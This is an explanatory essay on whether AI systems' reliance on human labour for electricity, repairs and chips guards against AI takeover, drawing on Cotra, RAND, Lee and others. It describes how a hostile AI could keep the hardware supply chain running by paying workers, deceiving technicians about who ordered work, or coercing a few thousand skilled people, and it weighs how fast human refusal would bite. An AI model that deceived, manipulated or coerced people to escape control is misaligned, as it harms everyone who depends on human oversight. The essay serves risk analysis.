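An AI system that acted against its operators would still depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. This dependence is a real obstacle to human extinction because, as Cotra points out, AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. A scientist at the research organisation RAND, writing in Scientific American, lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: a goal that involves extinction, control of the physical systems that could cause it, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on without people.

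The obstacle deters a system only if the system values its own survival and correctly judges its situation, including what its robots can do. Otherwise, the system could still cause a catastrophe.

An AI system's dependence on human labour gives people much less protection if the system seizes power and keeps them working. Cotra considers such a takeover plausible, and history supports her, because rulers have always needed their subjects' labour and many have still kept control for decades.

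Paying people would be the simplest method. Most of the people who sustain AI hardware already work for wages and have no say in how customers use it. An AI system with access to money could place orders, pay invoices and leave the supply chain to work as usual, without having to win these workers over.

Deception would also be fairly easy in a chain this long, and workers who were deceived would not know that they had a reason to refuse. A technician who receives a request to replace a compute tray cannot tell from the request whether a manager or an AI system decided on it. A company that makes cooling pumps knows even less about how they will be used.

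Coercion becomes more practical as the hardware loop needs fewer people. If a million people have suitable skills and 1 percent of them would help an AI system, willingly or under threat, the system has 10,000 helpers. That is too few for a loop that needs 100,000 people but enough for one that needs 1,000. Cotra argues that once the loop needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes an important part of takeover scenarios.

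Lee thinks that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost. An AI system would then need fewer experts. Lee still expects it to need tens of millions of workers, and hopes that people would refuse to live that way.

How quickly a successful refusal takes effect depends on who refuses and how. Staff at a power plant or data centre could shut down hardware within hours if they still controlled the switches. If technicians only stopped making repairs, a data centre would lose a tenth of its capacity in between a few days and about two years, by the earlier estimates. If chip engineers stopped work, existing chips would keep running for years. Cutting off the electricity would be quicker, but hospitals, water supplies and homes often depend on the same grid.

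Some attacks using AI would not require a hardware loop. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links slow the economic benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can disable a whole system. His example is a person who misuses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The need for human labour also protects people from their rulers. Binder argues that governments have had to take some account of their citizens because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers with an automated industry and army would no longer have that reason, much as some governments with large oil revenues can already ignore their populations. The danger would then come from the people who controlled the AI, even if it obeyed them perfectly.

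Cotra wants researchers to map the whole AI production chain, estimate how many people it could lose without harming the AI systems, and track that number over time. A fall in the number of people the chain needs, from tens of millions to a few thousand, would remove most of the protection that human labour now provides, even if machines were still years away from running the loop on their own.
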